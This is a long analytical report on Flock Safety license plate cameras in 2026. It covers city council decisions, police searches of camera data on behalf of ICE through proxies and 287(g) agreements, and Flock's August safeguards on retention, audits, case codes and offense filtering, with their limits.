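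San Jose is the closer comparison with Mountain View because it is a neighbor and voted two weeks later. On March 10, 2026, its council unanimously kept a network of 474 cameras. Police said their audits had found no access that broke city policy or state law, so the council was considering a possible failure rather than one that had already happened, as in Mountain View. Police Chief Paul Joseph told the council he had never seen a technology do so much for public safety.

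The council attached several conditions, as Piedmont Exedra reported:

- police keep plate data for 30 days instead of a year
- no cameras outside abortion clinics, consulates, places of worship or clinics that offer gender-affirming care
- outside agencies must state the type of crime and a case number
- a senior officer must approve requests from agencies that have no data agreement with San Jose

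The cut in storage time is substantial, because a year of records can reveal much more about a person's habits than a month of records can. Yet San Jose still keeps data about twice as long as Flagstaff did when it gave up its cameras. Nick Hidalgo, an ACLU attorney, welcomed the changes but said that outside agencies should need a warrant. A coalition of advocacy groups had sued the city in November over warrantless searches. Requiring a warrant would make it much harder for an officer to run a quick search as a favor to ICE, though it would also slow the ordinary searches for which San Jose values the system.

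Saratoga, a small city nearby, contracts with the Santa Clara County sheriff for policing, so it had no say when the county's supervisors voted on February 24 to drop Flock. The vote left deputies unable to use the city's 72 cameras, most of which residents had paid for. Mayor Chuck Page was furious, and he had a good argument. The sheriff's office gave no other agency access to its Flock system and audited its use every two weeks, so an officer elsewhere could not search Saratoga's cameras for ICE. Dropping Flock therefore removed only a small risk, while Saratoga lost the use of plate readers, which the sheriff credited with 66 arrests in that part of the county since 2022.

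San Jose's council left its Flock cameras in place in a unanimous vote, but it also told the city manager's office to look into other vendors. Council member Peter Ortiz had urged that step because he wanted to end the contract immediately but didn't think he had the votes. The contract ran only until June, according to KTVU's *Flock surveillance cameras will stay in San Jose, but vote enacts revisions* (2026).

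## Immigration searches that continued after January 2026

Oakland, San Diego and San Jose kept their cameras because they believed tighter settings and regular audits would keep immigration agents out. Elsewhere, police kept running searches for those agents. The number of these searches is hard to determine because no public log covers all of Flock's network. Some of the figures published after January 2026 are also for searches made before Flock added the federal sharing switch that month.

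| Whose log | Period | Searches in it | Before or after the January changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alvin school district, Texas | December 2025 to early January 2026 | 620 labeled as immigration | Mostly before |
| Ball State University, Indiana | January 2026 | 38 for immigration by Florida's wildlife police, plus some by other agencies | During |
| San Francisco police | May 2025 to May 2026 | 299 for federal and out-of-state agencies, none labeled as immigration | Both |
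| Shaker Heights, Ohio | April 2026 | 41 related to immigration | After |

Of these four sets of searches, only those from Shaker Heights clearly took place after the changes, but they show that the searches didn't stop. They provide little evidence of how well Flock's immigration filter works, because the city had left it off. Alvin and Ball State apparently had too, and Flock doesn't apply the filter automatically in Texas or Indiana.

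### School cameras in Texas

The 74 published its investigation with The Guardian in February 2026. It used audit logs from six Texas school districts, which it got from the NOTICE Coalition, a network of researchers and advocates who oppose the surveillance of young people. The detailed numbers come from the Alvin school district, whose eight cameras have cost it more than $50,000 since 2023. Before the searches in Alvin's log, Flock had removed federal accounts from the nationwide lookup and offered every police customer the immigration filter. Flock introduced the federal sharing switch after most of those searches, but the switch would not have prevented any of them because local and state police ran them.

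The total of 620 should be adjusted because one sheriff's deputy in Grant County, Indiana, ran 238 of those searches, all with the reason "Immigration (civil/administrative) – Test". The county's chief deputy said they were part of "a confidential investigation" and did not elaborate. The deputy may have been trying out the software or using "test" as a cover for something else. Without the deputy's searches, the log has 382 immigration searches, or about 52 in every 100,000. That is close to the rate of 49 per 100,000 in Shaker Heights over roughly the same weeks, probably because many of the same nationwide searches appear in both logs.

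The 74 also found that civil immigration reasons were more than twice as common as criminal ones. If that comparison included the Indiana deputy's 238 "test" searches, the remaining civil and criminal searches may have been about equally common.

Some police departments said their searches were unrelated to deportation. Police in Mesquite, Texas, said they were looking for a felony suspect who officers believed was in the country illegally. A detective in Little Elm had chosen "immigration" as the search reason while helping the Department of Homeland Security with a sex crimes case and a terrorism case. His captain called that choice "not the best course of action". Texas City police attributed their search to a clerical error.

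Other departments confirmed that they were helping with immigration enforcement. In Carrollton, Georgia, federal agents had asked an officer with a Flock account to run searches for them. Lieutenant Blake Hitchcock said that if such agents want help with an immigration case, "we will assist them — no questions asked." A constable in Galveston County, Texas, said deputies had used Flock to learn the "locations and travel patterns" of immigrants they wanted to arrest, and that the searches had led to several arrests. Outsiders mostly depend on statements like his to learn the results of searches.

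Alvin's settings seem to stop the district's own officers from searching its cameras for immigration purposes, but police from other states could still do so. None of the police officials who spoke to The 74 said they used the audit logs to check outsiders' searches of their data. Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) thought the volume made such reviews practically impossible. That is true of comparing 733,000 searches with case files, but searching a spreadsheet for the word "immigration" takes a few minutes and would have shown Alvin most of what the reporters found.

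### Wildlife officers and the 287(g) program

404 Media got the Ball State log from David Covucci, a journalist who covers college sports. At least nine agencies besides the wildlife police ran immigration-related searches of the university's cameras in January, including the Texas Department of Public Safety, the Nebraska State Patrol and the Tennessee Highway Patrol.

Each of the wildlife officers' searches covered more than 5,000 networks. The 74 put Flock's total at about 7,000, so at the end of January a Florida officer working for ICE could still search data from most of Flock's customers. The Dallas search in March 2025 had covered 6,674 networks, so the drop was modest for a year of product changes and bad publicity. The number may have fallen because cities turned on the filter or left National Lookup. But Flock also took Virginia out of nationwide sharing during 2025, and California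 at around the time of the Dallas search, so the filter probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

Florida's wildlife officers can work for ICE under 287(g), a federal program that lets DHS give state and local police some of the powers of immigration officers. Governor Ron DeSantis enrolled nearly 800 wildlife officers in August 2025. His office told 404 Media that every state law enforcement agency in Florida has a 287(g) agreement. Nationally, the program has grown by 600% in President Trump's second term, according to The 74, and ICE counted agreements in more than 2,300 jurisdictions by August 2026.

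Nobody seems to have published how many of those 2,300 jurisdictions use Flock. The figure also leaves out police who help ICE without a formal agreement. Of the ten agencies that ran the most immigration searches in Alvin's log, only three took part in 287(g). A city that cut off every 287(g) agency would probably still get immigration searches from other agencies.

Jay Stanley of the ACLU told 404 Media that 287(g) had made the question of federal access to Flock "almost moot", since so many local police now work closely with ICE. That is roughly true for a city in National Lookup with the filter off. But it still matters whether ICE has its own account, because an agent with a login can search without going through a local officer, who could refuse the request or ask for a warrant.

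A Florida state trooper described to the Washington Examiner how the requests work. ICE officers call him about someone they plan to arrest and tell him what car the person drives. If they can show him a warrant for the person's arrest or deportation, he looks up where the car has been and when it tends to pass by. ICE then uses that pattern to decide where to stop the driver. Tracking a driver's pattern is more intrusive than looking up a single sighting, and it depends on how long Flock keeps the records.

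The trooper also said that police need to know of "some kind of criminal activity" before they search for anyone. That doesn't fit his account of deportation warrants, since being deportable isn't in itself a crime and ICE agents can issue such warrants without a judge. Still, he asks to see a warrant, which is stricter than the practice Hitchcock described in Georgia. A former senior ICE official said that police began sharing Flock data with the agency before Trump returned to office, and did so more often as departments signed up with both Flock and ICE.

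### San Francisco's audit

San Francisco's audit found a similar arrangement in a state that forbids it. On June 17, 2026, Police Chief Derrick Lew told the city's police commission that outsiders had "improperly" searched its Flock data 299 times in about a year. The searches had gone through two intermediaries, as Mission Local (2026) reported:

- The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center is a "fusion center", an office that passes information among local, state and federal agencies. San Francisco had authorized it to search the city's cameras.
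- The center let analysts at the Western States Information Network, a federally funded group in Sacramento, use its access at night. Those analysts ran the searches for the outside agencies.

The analysts were reportedly unaware of the California law, which is hard to excuse in an organization whose job is to share police information.

*San Francisco Police Cuts Off Proxied License Plate Queries* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the audit covered logs from May 1, 2025, and that the searches stopped after May 12, 2026. The searches therefore began before the January changes and continued for months afterward. In February, Flock had told California police that they could no longer set up sharing with federal or out-of-state agencies, even by mistake. The analysts in Sacramento didn't need to set up sharing, because Flock's software treated each of their searches as coming from an authorized California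 agency.

About three dozen agencies had asked for searches, including the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US Marshals and the Oregon state police. Their stated reasons ranged from homicide and kidnapping to poaching. Lew said none of the searches mentioned immigration enforcement, and none of the requests came from ICE or any other part of DHS. The audit is good evidence that federal agencies could still get California data through a willing colleague, but it isn't evidence that immigration agents did.

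Mission Local pointed out that ICE could still have received the data from one of the other agencies. The IRS, for example, gave ICE the addresses of about 47,000 people in 2025. But those addresses came from tax records, and nobody has presented an example of the IRS sharing a San Francisco plate search with ICE.

Flock said that no federal agency had directly accessed San Francisco's system, Local News Matters reported. That seems to be true of the 299 searches. The police also said that no out-of-state or federal agency had "ever" had direct access. Brian Hofer, who runs the civil rights group Secure Justice, disputed this. His group's review found that 3,841 agencies outside California searched San Francisco's data more than 1.7 million times in 2024 and 2025. If those agencies used their own accounts, as they would have in National Lookup, the police department's claim is false.

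The audit did detect the searches. They reached more than 500 other agencies' networks, and Lew said San Francisco was the only department to notice. It immediately cut off the intelligence center's access. According to the minutes of the San Francisco Police Commission (2026), neither intermediary had access as of the June 17 meeting.

*City report on Flock cameras finds no sanctuary violation by SFPD* (Daly and Solinsky Duryea, 2026) describes a September city report that found police had not violated San Francisco's sanctuary rules, which limit help with immigration enforcement. The city report also recommended five changes, including deleting plate data after 30 days. Its finding is consistent with Lew's account, but it doesn't excuse the searches under the state's plate data law, which applies regardless of a search's purpose. The mayor tightened the rules but didn't adopt every recommendation,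 according to *SF Adds New Flock Safeguards Following Human Rights Commission Investigation* (Maxwell, 2026).

### How an ICE list reaches local cameras

Police can also help ICE without searching for anything. In June 2026, EFF reported that some departments had set their Flock cameras to look out for plates that ICE had put on a national list. The process works like this:

1. ICE adds a person to the Immigration Violator File, which is part of the FBI's National Crime Information Center (NCIC) database. If ICE has reasonable grounds to believe that the person is driving a particular car, it can include the plate.
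2. The FBI sends the NCIC lists to local police.
3. In Flock's settings, a police administrator opens a drop-down menu and picks which NCIC topics to use. The choices include stolen vehicles, missing persons and immigration violators.
4. Flock's software compares each plate that the department's cameras read with the chosen lists.
5. If a plate matches, the department gets an alert. Flock says ICE does not get one, but local officers can call ICE or stop the car themselves.

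The search filter doesn't affect these alerts, because no officer enters a reason for it to check. Turning off federal sharing doesn't stop them either, because ICE never accesses the local department's data. A city could leave National Lookup and turn on every filter, and its officers would still get an alert whenever a car on ICE's list drove past a camera.

Flock told EFF by email that "local agencies add/remove license plates from the NCIC list". The FBI's operating manual allows only ICE to enter or maintain records in the immigration file, though Flock's statement may be true of other NCIC files. The immigration file covers people whom the government deported for drug trafficking or serious violent crimes, and people who have violated some part of immigration law. It can include plates linked to administrative warrants, which no judge has reviewed. An alert may therefore concern a dangerous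 felon or someone with no criminal record.

The police department in Sparks, Nevada, lists immigration enforcement as a prohibited use on its public Flock page, but its records show that it uses the Immigration Violator list. This could be an oversight, because an administrator who wants alerts for stolen cars might select every topic on the menu without thinking about what each contains.

EFF asked departments around the country for their settings and had heard from 13 by late June. Some had the immigration list on, while others used NCIC lists with that one off. So a city can keep its alerts for stolen cars and missing people without helping ICE, as long as someone checks the settings. Thirteen departments are too few to show how common it is to have the immigration list on, and EFF's report does not count alerts or arrests. If it hasn't already, Flock could remove the immigration list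 option in states that forbid such help, as it disabled National Lookup in California.

### Whether local agencies really decide

Flock usually responds to such reports by saying that the choice belongs to its customers. Its spokesperson told 404 Media that Flock blocks immigration searches "within the product itself" where helping federal immigration agents is illegal. Where such help is legal, the spokesperson said, "customers and their local values determine how they choose to enforce the law."

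The first half of that reply overstates what the product can do, because the filter doesn't stop searches that give a vague reason and never checks hotlist alerts.

The second half is true of the department that runs a search, but much less true of the one that owns the cameras. Ball State decided only to take part in National Lookup, and Florida's governor and police then decided to use the university's cameras for ICE. The officer running a search can't easily follow the owner's wishes either. Lieutenant Curtis Phillip of the Mesquite police told The 74 that there is "no efficient mechanism" for leaving school districts out of a shared search.

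Flock can fairly reply that Ball State could have turned on the immigration filter and still helped other police look for kidnapped children. In 2020, for example, Carrollton officers used Flock to rescue a one-year-old who had been kidnapped at gunpoint about 60 miles away. But Flock chose to leave the filter off by default in most states, so leaving it off doesn't reflect a university's values if the university has never heard of it.

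Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, also criticized this arrangement in September 2026, faulting makers of plate readers for relying on police departments to monitor themselves (Robles, 2026, *Flock camera systems receive bipartisan scrutiny from senators*). Flock later gave cities a way to restrict outside searches by type of offense, so they can at least refuse a category of search in advance.

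### The claim about Homeland Security contracts

In November 2026, Flock spokesperson Courtney Terlecki told The Atlantic that every other major provider of license plate readers had a contract with DHS and Flock did not. The news site Futurism reported the statement in *ICE Is Spiking Its Use of Flock Cameras to Apprehend Immigrants* (Wilkins, 2026). By October, Flock's web page denied only a contract with ICE. Terlecki's statement also covers CBP and the rest of DHS, so the web page's narrower wording probably wasn't a sign of a new DHS contract.

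Part of Terlecki's claim holds up, since the Washington Examiner also reported that neither ICE nor CBP had a contract with Flock as of August. ICE does buy plate data. In November it was moving to extend a contract for nationwide data, according to Immigration Analytics' *ICE License Plate Readers* (2026). Whether Flock is the "only" major provider without such a contract depends on which companies count as major, and Terlecki's quoted statement names none. A city thinking of replacing Flock has reason to ask each competitor whether it has a contract with ICE or CBP, since the city might otherwise end up with a vendor that sells to ICE directly.

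The claim is weak reassurance about ICE's access, because neither the 2025 HSI trial nor the searches by police in Florida, Texas and Georgia required a contract. A contract would at least have given the public a document setting out what ICE could search and for what purpose. When an officer runs a plate as a favor, the only record may be a line in an audit log.

In the same Atlantic article, Chad Marlow of the ACLU said that ICE agents had obtained thousands of lookups by using local police as proxies. According to Wilkins, Marlow also said there were "no actual speed bumps within the system". The first statement is consistent with the public logs, but the second is too strong, because the offense menu and the filter are obstacles, though minor ones.

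Wilkins's headline says that ICE is "spiking" its use of Flock cameras, but his article doesn't give figures for two different dates, so it doesn't establish an increase. The spread of 287(g) makes an increase plausible. In Shaker Heights, the one place with comparable counts, the rate of immigration-labeled searches fell during early 2026, which could reflect fewer immigration searches or more careful labeling.

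### The October letter to ICE

Members of Congress had mostly directed their questions at Flock. As late as September 2026, Senator Adam Schiff of California asked the company about ICE's access to plate data (Coffey, 2026, *Sen. Schiff questions Flock Safety over ICE access*). In late October, about three dozen lawmakers, led by Representatives Brittany Pettersen of Colorado and Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, wrote instead to ICE's acting director, David Venturella.

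The lawmakers objected to surveillance "without judicial authorization, contractual safeguards, or public transparency", and called it a quiet expansion of a federal surveillance system. The lack of a contract, which Flock often cites in its defense, was what worried them.

But their evidence was probably old. Pettersen's press release, which Targeted News Service republished on October 23, cited a "recent investigation" that found more than 4,000 searches. That looks like 404 Media's count from the Danville log, which Security Systems News says covers June 2024 to May 2025. If so, every search came before Flock restricted federal accounts or introduced its keyword filter, and the figure can't show whether those changes worked.

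ICE was nevertheless the right agency to ask, because it could find out from its own agents how often they request searches and from whom, regardless of the reasons local officers enter. On October 27, DeFlock The USA's *Congress Presses ICE Over Unchecked ALPR Surveillance* (2026) reported that it was still unclear how ICE would respond. No answer seems to have become public by early December.

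## The August 2026 changes to retention, sharing and search auditing

Flock's software had recorded every search for years, but the records were of little use unless someone at a police department reviewed them. In April 2026, Flock released Audit Assistance, which automates part of that review. It monitors searches continuously and shows a department's administrator or commanders any pattern outside the department's typical usage, according to Police Magazine's *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance, Its Latest Trust & Compliance Tool* (2026). Departments pay nothing extra for it. In August, after reports that officers had used the cameras to stalk people, Flock announced that it would make the tool mandatory and change several other rules.

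### What Audit Assistance looks for

Flock has disclosed only a few of the tool's triggers. They include repeated searches for one plate and bursts of searches in the middle of the night, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network*, a reprint of a Washington Post story. Another is a search for the same plate under several case numbers, Techlicious reported. Flock keeps the full criteria secret, arguing that bad actors could use them to avoid detection. The secrecy is reasonable, but it means a city council can't tell whether the tool would ever flag a search made on ICE's behalf.

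By mid-August about a third of Flock's 7,000 law enforcement agencies had turned the tool on. The sheriff of Bibb County, Georgia, credited it with exposing three former deputies accused of tracking people they knew personally. Police in Savannah fired six employees the same week, Rankin and Lauer reported, over accusations that they had looked up friends and family and let an officer from another agency use the city's cameras. Savannah said it had learned of the misuse through Flock's tool, but it isn't clear which behavior set off the alert. The accusation about the outside officer most resembles the immigration problem, because federal agents have also borrowed local access.

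These cases show only that the tool catches some misuse. Chad Marlow pointed out in the ACLU's reply to the August announcement that nobody knows how many officers misuse Flock, so the tool could be catching 95% of them or 5%. He wanted an independent evaluation. Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project told the Post that he wouldn't let the tool replace human audits until there was evidence that it works.

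An audit can also flag searches that turn out to be legitimate. ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026) reports that the sheriff's office in Hall County, Georgia, reviewed 758 Flock searches, marked 85 for closer scrutiny and then tied some of those to homicide investigations, stolen vehicles and arrest orders. That review may not have used Audit Assistance, but it gives an idea of the work involved in checking an alert.

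The tool has a more basic weakness for immigration searches because it compares searches with what is typical for the department, and at an agency like Florida's wildlife police, running searches for ICE is typical. The alert also goes to the department that ran the search, and apparently not to a city whose cameras the officer searched.

### What Flock announced on August 13

About a week before the announcement, the Washington Post had reported that at least 50 officers had been accused, charged or convicted in cases that involved using Flock or other plate readers to spy on people, including girlfriends and ex-wives. Langley told the Post that he had left the safeguards optional because he expected state and local lawmakers to require them. "And they haven't," he said. In WKBW's *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns*, he said that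 many people had told him they didn't trust the police, and that he had come to think Flock had a responsibility, "maybe an obligation even," to set the standard. A year earlier, Flock's communications chief had said that policing the police was not the company's job.

The measures differ in how binding they are. Langley (2026), in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, set out these terms:

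| Measure | Who has to adopt it | When | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-day retention | Nobody; it is the default for new police customers and a recommendation to existing ones | No deadline | An existing customer that wants the shorter period |
| Evidence Mode | Nobody | "In the coming weeks" | Detectives, who choose what to keep |
| Offense filtering | Nobody | No deadline | The city that owns the cameras |
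| Audit Assistance | All police customers | End of 2026 | Administrators, who review the alerts |
| Automatic lockout | Apparently all police customers | No date given | Administrators, who decide whether to restore access |
| Case codes | All police customers | End of 2026 | Officers before each search, and administrators after an emergency search |
| Second login step | Every user | Early August 2026 | Every user |

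Flock made its measures against stalking compulsory but left offense filtering and shorter retention optional, although those two could do the most to limit immigration searches. Case codes and the second login step are relevant to both stalking and immigration searches. The login step makes it harder for a federal agent to use a local officer's password, as one did in Loveland, but the officer could still read the login code to the agent over the phone.

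### Who gets seven-day retention

Several news reports made the retention change sound broader than it was. *Flock tightens guardrails aimed at stopping cops* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that Flock was reducing its standard retention period to a week, which would limit anyone's ability to reconstruct where a car had been. A reader could easily conclude that every Flock camera would soon delete its records after a week.

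The new seven-day default doesn't automatically apply to existing customers, Watford reported for the news service Stateline. Two weeks later, Flock Safety's *What Flock's Privacy and Security Updates Mean for Private Sector Customers* (2026) specified that the default applies only to new law enforcement customers and that businesses and homeowner associations keep their existing terms. A city that stored plate data for 30 days in July therefore still does, unless it asked for a change.

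Langley called the existing retention periods "democratically approved." That is true of San Jose, where the council voted for 30 days. But 30 days was Flock's default for nine years, and in a city that accepted the default, probably nobody voted on it. Flock's policy also lets cities choose periods of up to a year with prior approval from an elected official or governing body, the Post reported.

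Still, shorter retention may be the most useful of the changes against immigration searches, because it works no matter what an officer types. The Florida trooper who looks up cars for ICE wants to know when a car tends to pass a camera. With 30 days of records, he can see whether it comes by every Tuesday morning, but a week of records covers only one Tuesday. A week may still reveal a daily commute, but a car that last passed a camera ten days ago won't show up.

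Flock's figures suggest that a seven-day limit would hinder police only modestly. Langley wrote that when officers search without a full plate, they do so within a week over 90% of the time. The ACLU quoted another Flock statement that applied roughly the same figure to all searches. National Lookup accepts only full plates, so Langley's figure excludes the searches that reach the most cities. If the figure holds only for searches without a full plate, a seven-day limit would hinder police more than Flock suggested, and would also block more immigration searches.

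The ACLU recommends keeping license plate data for 48 hours. In Security Management's *Clocking Flock*, Andrew Ferguson, a George Washington University law professor who studies police surveillance, pointed to a New Hampshire law that requires deletion within minutes. He asked why police need to keep the data for 30 days.

### What Evidence Mode might keep

Seven days is too short for some investigations, so Flock added Evidence Mode alongside the new default. It moves selected plate data into long-term storage. Customers that adopt the seven-day period get Evidence Mode free.

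Langley wrote in his post that detectives use the feature to preserve "specific ALPR data" for an active investigation. The company statement that Marlow quoted is broader: "when a search is tied to a case number, that data is preserved." Because Flock is also requiring a case number for nearly every search, this could mean that nearly every search preserves some data.

In Marlow's worst case, Evidence Mode keeps all the data a search covers. A nationwide search covers most of Flock's cameras, so the seven-day limit would then have almost no effect. That seems unlikely, if only because Flock would be promising shorter storage while keeping nearly everything. More plausibly, the feature would keep only the data that matches a search. Marlow objected that even this would preserve location data on many people police don't suspect of anything.

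Keeping the matches would undo much of the benefit of a shorter retention period for someone ICE is looking for. An officer could look up the person's car once a week, save each week's sightings and after a month have a record of movements that seven-day retention would otherwise have erased. A city that adopts seven-day retention should ask Flock whether an outside department can preserve data from the city's cameras, and who can delete it afterward.

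### An immigration search from City B

Offense filtering lets a city decide which kinds of crime other agencies can search its cameras for. In Langley's example, City A lets City B search for stolen vehicles, missing persons and violent crime but blocks searches related to immigration enforcement. City A's administrator has to set this up.

Suppose an ICE agent asks an officer in City B to find a car. The officer enters the plate and a case code, then picks the immigration category from the offense menu. Flock's software compares that choice with City A's list and presumably leaves City A's cameras out of the search. The officer can still search other cities that allow it, but City A has kept its data from ICE without anyone reading a log.

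Now suppose the officer picks "stolen vehicle" instead. City A allows such searches, so the software checks its cameras, and the officer can tell ICE where the car has been. Flock's other safeguards would probably miss this:

- The keyword filter blocks the search only if the officer also types something like "ICE".
- The case code raises no alarm if the officer enters the number of a real case.
- Audit Assistance is unlikely to flag one daytime search. It might flag an officer who keeps looking up the same plate, but the alert would go to City B.
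- The lockout applies only after the software has judged the officer's activity abnormal.

A supervisor in City B could catch the lie by opening the case file and seeing that it concerns a different car. But if City B's policy is to help ICE, the supervisor may not care. City A sees only a log entry for a stolen car. It could pick such entries at random, ask City B for the files and stop sharing if City B refuses, but the August announcement doesn't require City B to answer.

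Eric Atstupenas, general counsel of the Massachusetts Chiefs of Police Association, told Security Management that the weakest policy in a wide network governs the data in it. City A's filter gives its data more protection than that only if the officer in City B is honest.

Offense filtering can be stricter than the earlier keyword filter, which blocks only searches containing listed words. City A can now refuse every search except those for offenses it lists, and it can leave out "Other" and any category it finds too vague. To get around this, an officer would have to name a specific crime that didn't happen. The ACLU dismissed offense filtering as "not new" because officers had already gotten around the keyword filter, and it is right that the software can't detect a falsely named crime.

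Flock also hasn't explained how the filter treats a search with two offense types, which the menu allows. If an officer picks both "drugs" and "immigration", City A would want the software to block the search, but the software might let it through because City A permits drug searches.

Private customers didn't have the filter when Flock wrote to them in September, though the company promised it for later in the year. Until they get it, a mall or homeowner association that shares its cameras with police can't exclude immigration searches by offense type. It can stop sharing with a department, but then that department can't use its cameras to investigate thefts either.

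### How a case code could expose a favor for ICE

By the end of 2026, officers will have to enter a code from their department's records system before each search. They can skip it in an emergency, but Flock will flag every such search for the administrator to review. Langley called the results of the earlier, optional version "promising" but did not say what they were.

Isaacs welcomed the change and saw no reason why Flock hadn't designed the system that way from the start. He also thought lawmakers should require case numbers, because otherwise the public has to rely on one company for a basic safeguard.

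Marlow expects the code to fail for the same reason that typed explanations failed. But a code is easier to check than an explanation, since it should lead to a file about a particular car or person. It would also end searches that give only "investigation" and no case number. That improvement depends partly on whether Flock's software confirms that the case exists. The announcement doesn't mention such a check, and without one an officer might be able to enter any number.

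The requirement could have the most effect on informal favors. In Carrollton, Georgia, where police help federal agents "no questions asked," an officer who runs a plate for ICE will have to give a local case number or claim an emergency, which leaves more of a record than the search does now. In a city that forbids such help, a supervisor could use that record to discipline an officer. But a department that wants to help ICE can open a case for that purpose, and one with a 287(g) agreement may already have many immigration cases to cite.

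### Locking out an officer

Flock also plans to automatically suspend users whose activity meets its criteria for abnormal behavior until an administrator has reviewed that activity. Sources differ on how firm this plan was in August. Langley wrote that Flock "will institute" the lockout, and The Record's *Flock tightens privacy controls amid scandals over officer abuse* reported it as part of the mandatory package, but the Post described it as something Flock was still considering. Langley gave no launch date, so the end-of-year deadline for Audit Assistance may not apply to the lockout.

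A lockout could stop a stalker after a few searches instead of a few hundred. The main risk is that the wrong person reviews the suspension. In some towns the administrator is the police chief, and the Post found that some of the officers accused of misuse were chiefs. One chief in Georgia searched for his ex-girlfriend's plate hundreds of times. At the University of Georgia Police Department, an IT employee with administrative access ran 85 unauthorized searches about a theft and a hit-and-run involving his wife, according to ABC News. Langley hoped that mayors and city managers would push for regular audits or supervision by outside police.

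When an officer stalks an ex-wife, her city and his department agree that the search was wrong, but they may disagree about an immigration search. An officer in Florida who looks up a car for ICE may be following his department's instructions, in which case an administrator who received an alert would just restore his access. Langley told the Post that Flock had "found cops that abused their power, and I want to find all of them." The Florida officer hasn't abused his power by his department's standards, even if the city that owns the camera forbids the search.

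Atstupenas thinks the certainty of review deters officers more than the severity of the penalty. He recommends that supervisors compare stated reasons with case records and audit searches at random times. Officers behave differently, he says, when they know that someone reads the logs, not just that the logs exist. Random audits would also work better than Flock's alerts for immigration searches, because supervisors can select searches that don't look unusual.

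### Warrants, and the case for the changes

Robert Frommer, a senior attorney at the Institute for Justice, told the Associated Press that the changes were "window dressing" from a company in "panic mode." He sees the underlying problem as police officers deciding whom to search for, and thinks judges should decide instead and issue "real warrants."

A warrant requirement would address City B's false label better than anything Flock announced. The officer would have to explain the search to a judge beforehand, and would have to lie to that judge to get around City A's rule. A judge would also normally want evidence of a crime, which many civil immigration cases lack. ICE's own administrative warrants wouldn't meet the requirement.

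Requiring a warrant for searches would slow investigations. Langley wrote that Flock assists police in more than a million solved crimes a year, and that in July it helped detect over 1,000 missing people and more than 20,000 stolen cars. Those are the company's figures, and "assists" is a broad term. A warrant rule wouldn't necessarily affect all of those cases, because police find many stolen cars through hotlist alerts rather than searches. But detectives who now search within minutes of a robbery would have to wait for a judge unless the rule made an exception for emergencies.

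Ferguson was less dismissive than Frommer. He told the Associated Press that the changes were "better than the opposite" but that the public should keep debating the rules and judges should have at least some control over access. He told Security Management that departments should set penalties in advance, so that a department that breaks the rules loses the technology.

Flock doesn't seem eager to impose that penalty. *Flock CEO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Langley said in October that the company had never dropped a customer over abuse of its cameras. He said that if a customer "knowingly broke the law, we would fire them." The word "knowingly" makes that test hard to meet, since a department can usually blame one officer or a misunderstanding. Flock has taken smaller steps, such as cutting 47 agencies off from Illinois data in 2025. The same sanction would suit a department caught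 mislabeling immigration searches, and the town would keep its own cameras.

Langley said he had previewed the changes to 100 police chiefs and all of them supported the plan. Their support suggests departments won't resist the new requirements much, though it may also mean the chiefs don't expect them to be very restrictive. Chuck Wexler, who heads the Police Executive Research Forum, a policing think tank, thought police could balance privacy against crime prevention, but said the balance was more likely to come from "department policy than company changes." That is true for immigration searches, but the policies that matter most are those of other cities' departments.

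Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, said that anyone with policing experience could have foreseen officers' "curiosity searches," because other police databases had already had the same problem. That supports the critics' complaint that Flock acted late. It also means that Flock could copy remedies already tested elsewhere, at least for personal misuse. Searches on behalf of ICE are less like that problem, because the officers aren't acting out of curiosity and often have their bosses' permission.

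### What Flock had delivered by early December

Flock already required the second login step when Langley announced the other changes. On September 22, it published the summary it had promised of a security review by Bishop Fox, a firm it had hired to attack its systems. Flock's page, *Flock Security Testing 2026*, describes the critical and high-risk findings as "Fixed and Independently Verified."

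Bishop Fox tested Flock's products from January 12 to March 27, 2026, and found two critical and seven high-risk vulnerabilities, according to *Flock now says it got hacked mere weeks before Bishop Fox arrived* (van Pelt, 2026). Only customers can get the full report. The summary said that nobody outside Flock had accessed customer data "as a result of this testing." Three days later, Flock's lawyers accused researcher Joshua Michael of using an exposed access key to take confidential data in November 2025. The data included the locations of customers' devices, which he had published as a map.

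Van Pelt argues that Flock either missed the breach or knew about it and published a misleading summary. Flock told customers that Michael had reported the exposed key in November 2025, that it had fixed the problem by December, and that it saw no sign of unauthorized access until the map appeared. By that account, Flock missed the breach. The summary could still be literally accurate, since Flock had fixed the problem before Bishop Fox started. But a city reading the summary wouldn't have learned that the key had been exposed or that someone had used it.

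Flock told customers that the breach exposed no plate images. Neither the breach nor the review has much to do with ICE, because security testers look for ways to break into a system, while the immigration searches came from people with valid logins. A city with secure cameras could still let through City B's false stolen-car search.

The status of the other measures is less certain. Flock's September post to private customers implied that police could already use offense filtering, but Evidence Mode and the lockout are harder to confirm. The November 11 version of Langley's post still placed the launch of Evidence Mode "in the coming weeks," three months after he first wrote that. Flock may have launched it without updating the sentence, but it does not seem to have announced the launch publicly.

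Audit Assistance and case codes become mandatory at the end of December. In August more than 4,000 police customers still had to adopt Audit Assistance, and Langley didn't say what would happen to a department that missed the deadline. Flock could presumably enable the tool for those departments, as it has changed other settings for whole states, but it can't make administrators read the alerts.

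On December 2, Flock announced that it was cutting 391 of its 1,409 jobs (28%) after what it called its most challenging year. It also promised to release a new product within weeks to combat misuse, but didn't explain how it would work. *Flock to Layoff More Than a Quarter of Staff* (Cox, 2026) traced the company's troubles to the 2025 reports of searches for ICE and of the Texas abortion search. But when describing the new product, the article gave officers spying on spouses and ex-girlfriends as its example of misuse, so the product may do as little about immigration searches as Audit Assistance does.

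## How cities judged the changes, April to December 2026

By the second half of 2026, immigration was only one of several reasons for a city to leave Flock. Some officials were reacting to searches for ICE, and many others to police who had used the cameras to follow particular people. In Los Angeles, the problem was the contract itself.

### Los Angeles and the contract

The Los Angeles police let their agreement with Flock expire on July 11, a month before the company announced its August measures. They objected to wording about how Flock collects and uses data and had asked the company to re-examine it, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *LAPD ending agreement with surveillance company Flock Safety* (2026). *LAPD suspends Flock Safety surveillance contract over data privacy disagreements* (Fajardo, 2026) described a dispute over data ownership and privacy and reported that activists were pressing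 the department to drop the company.

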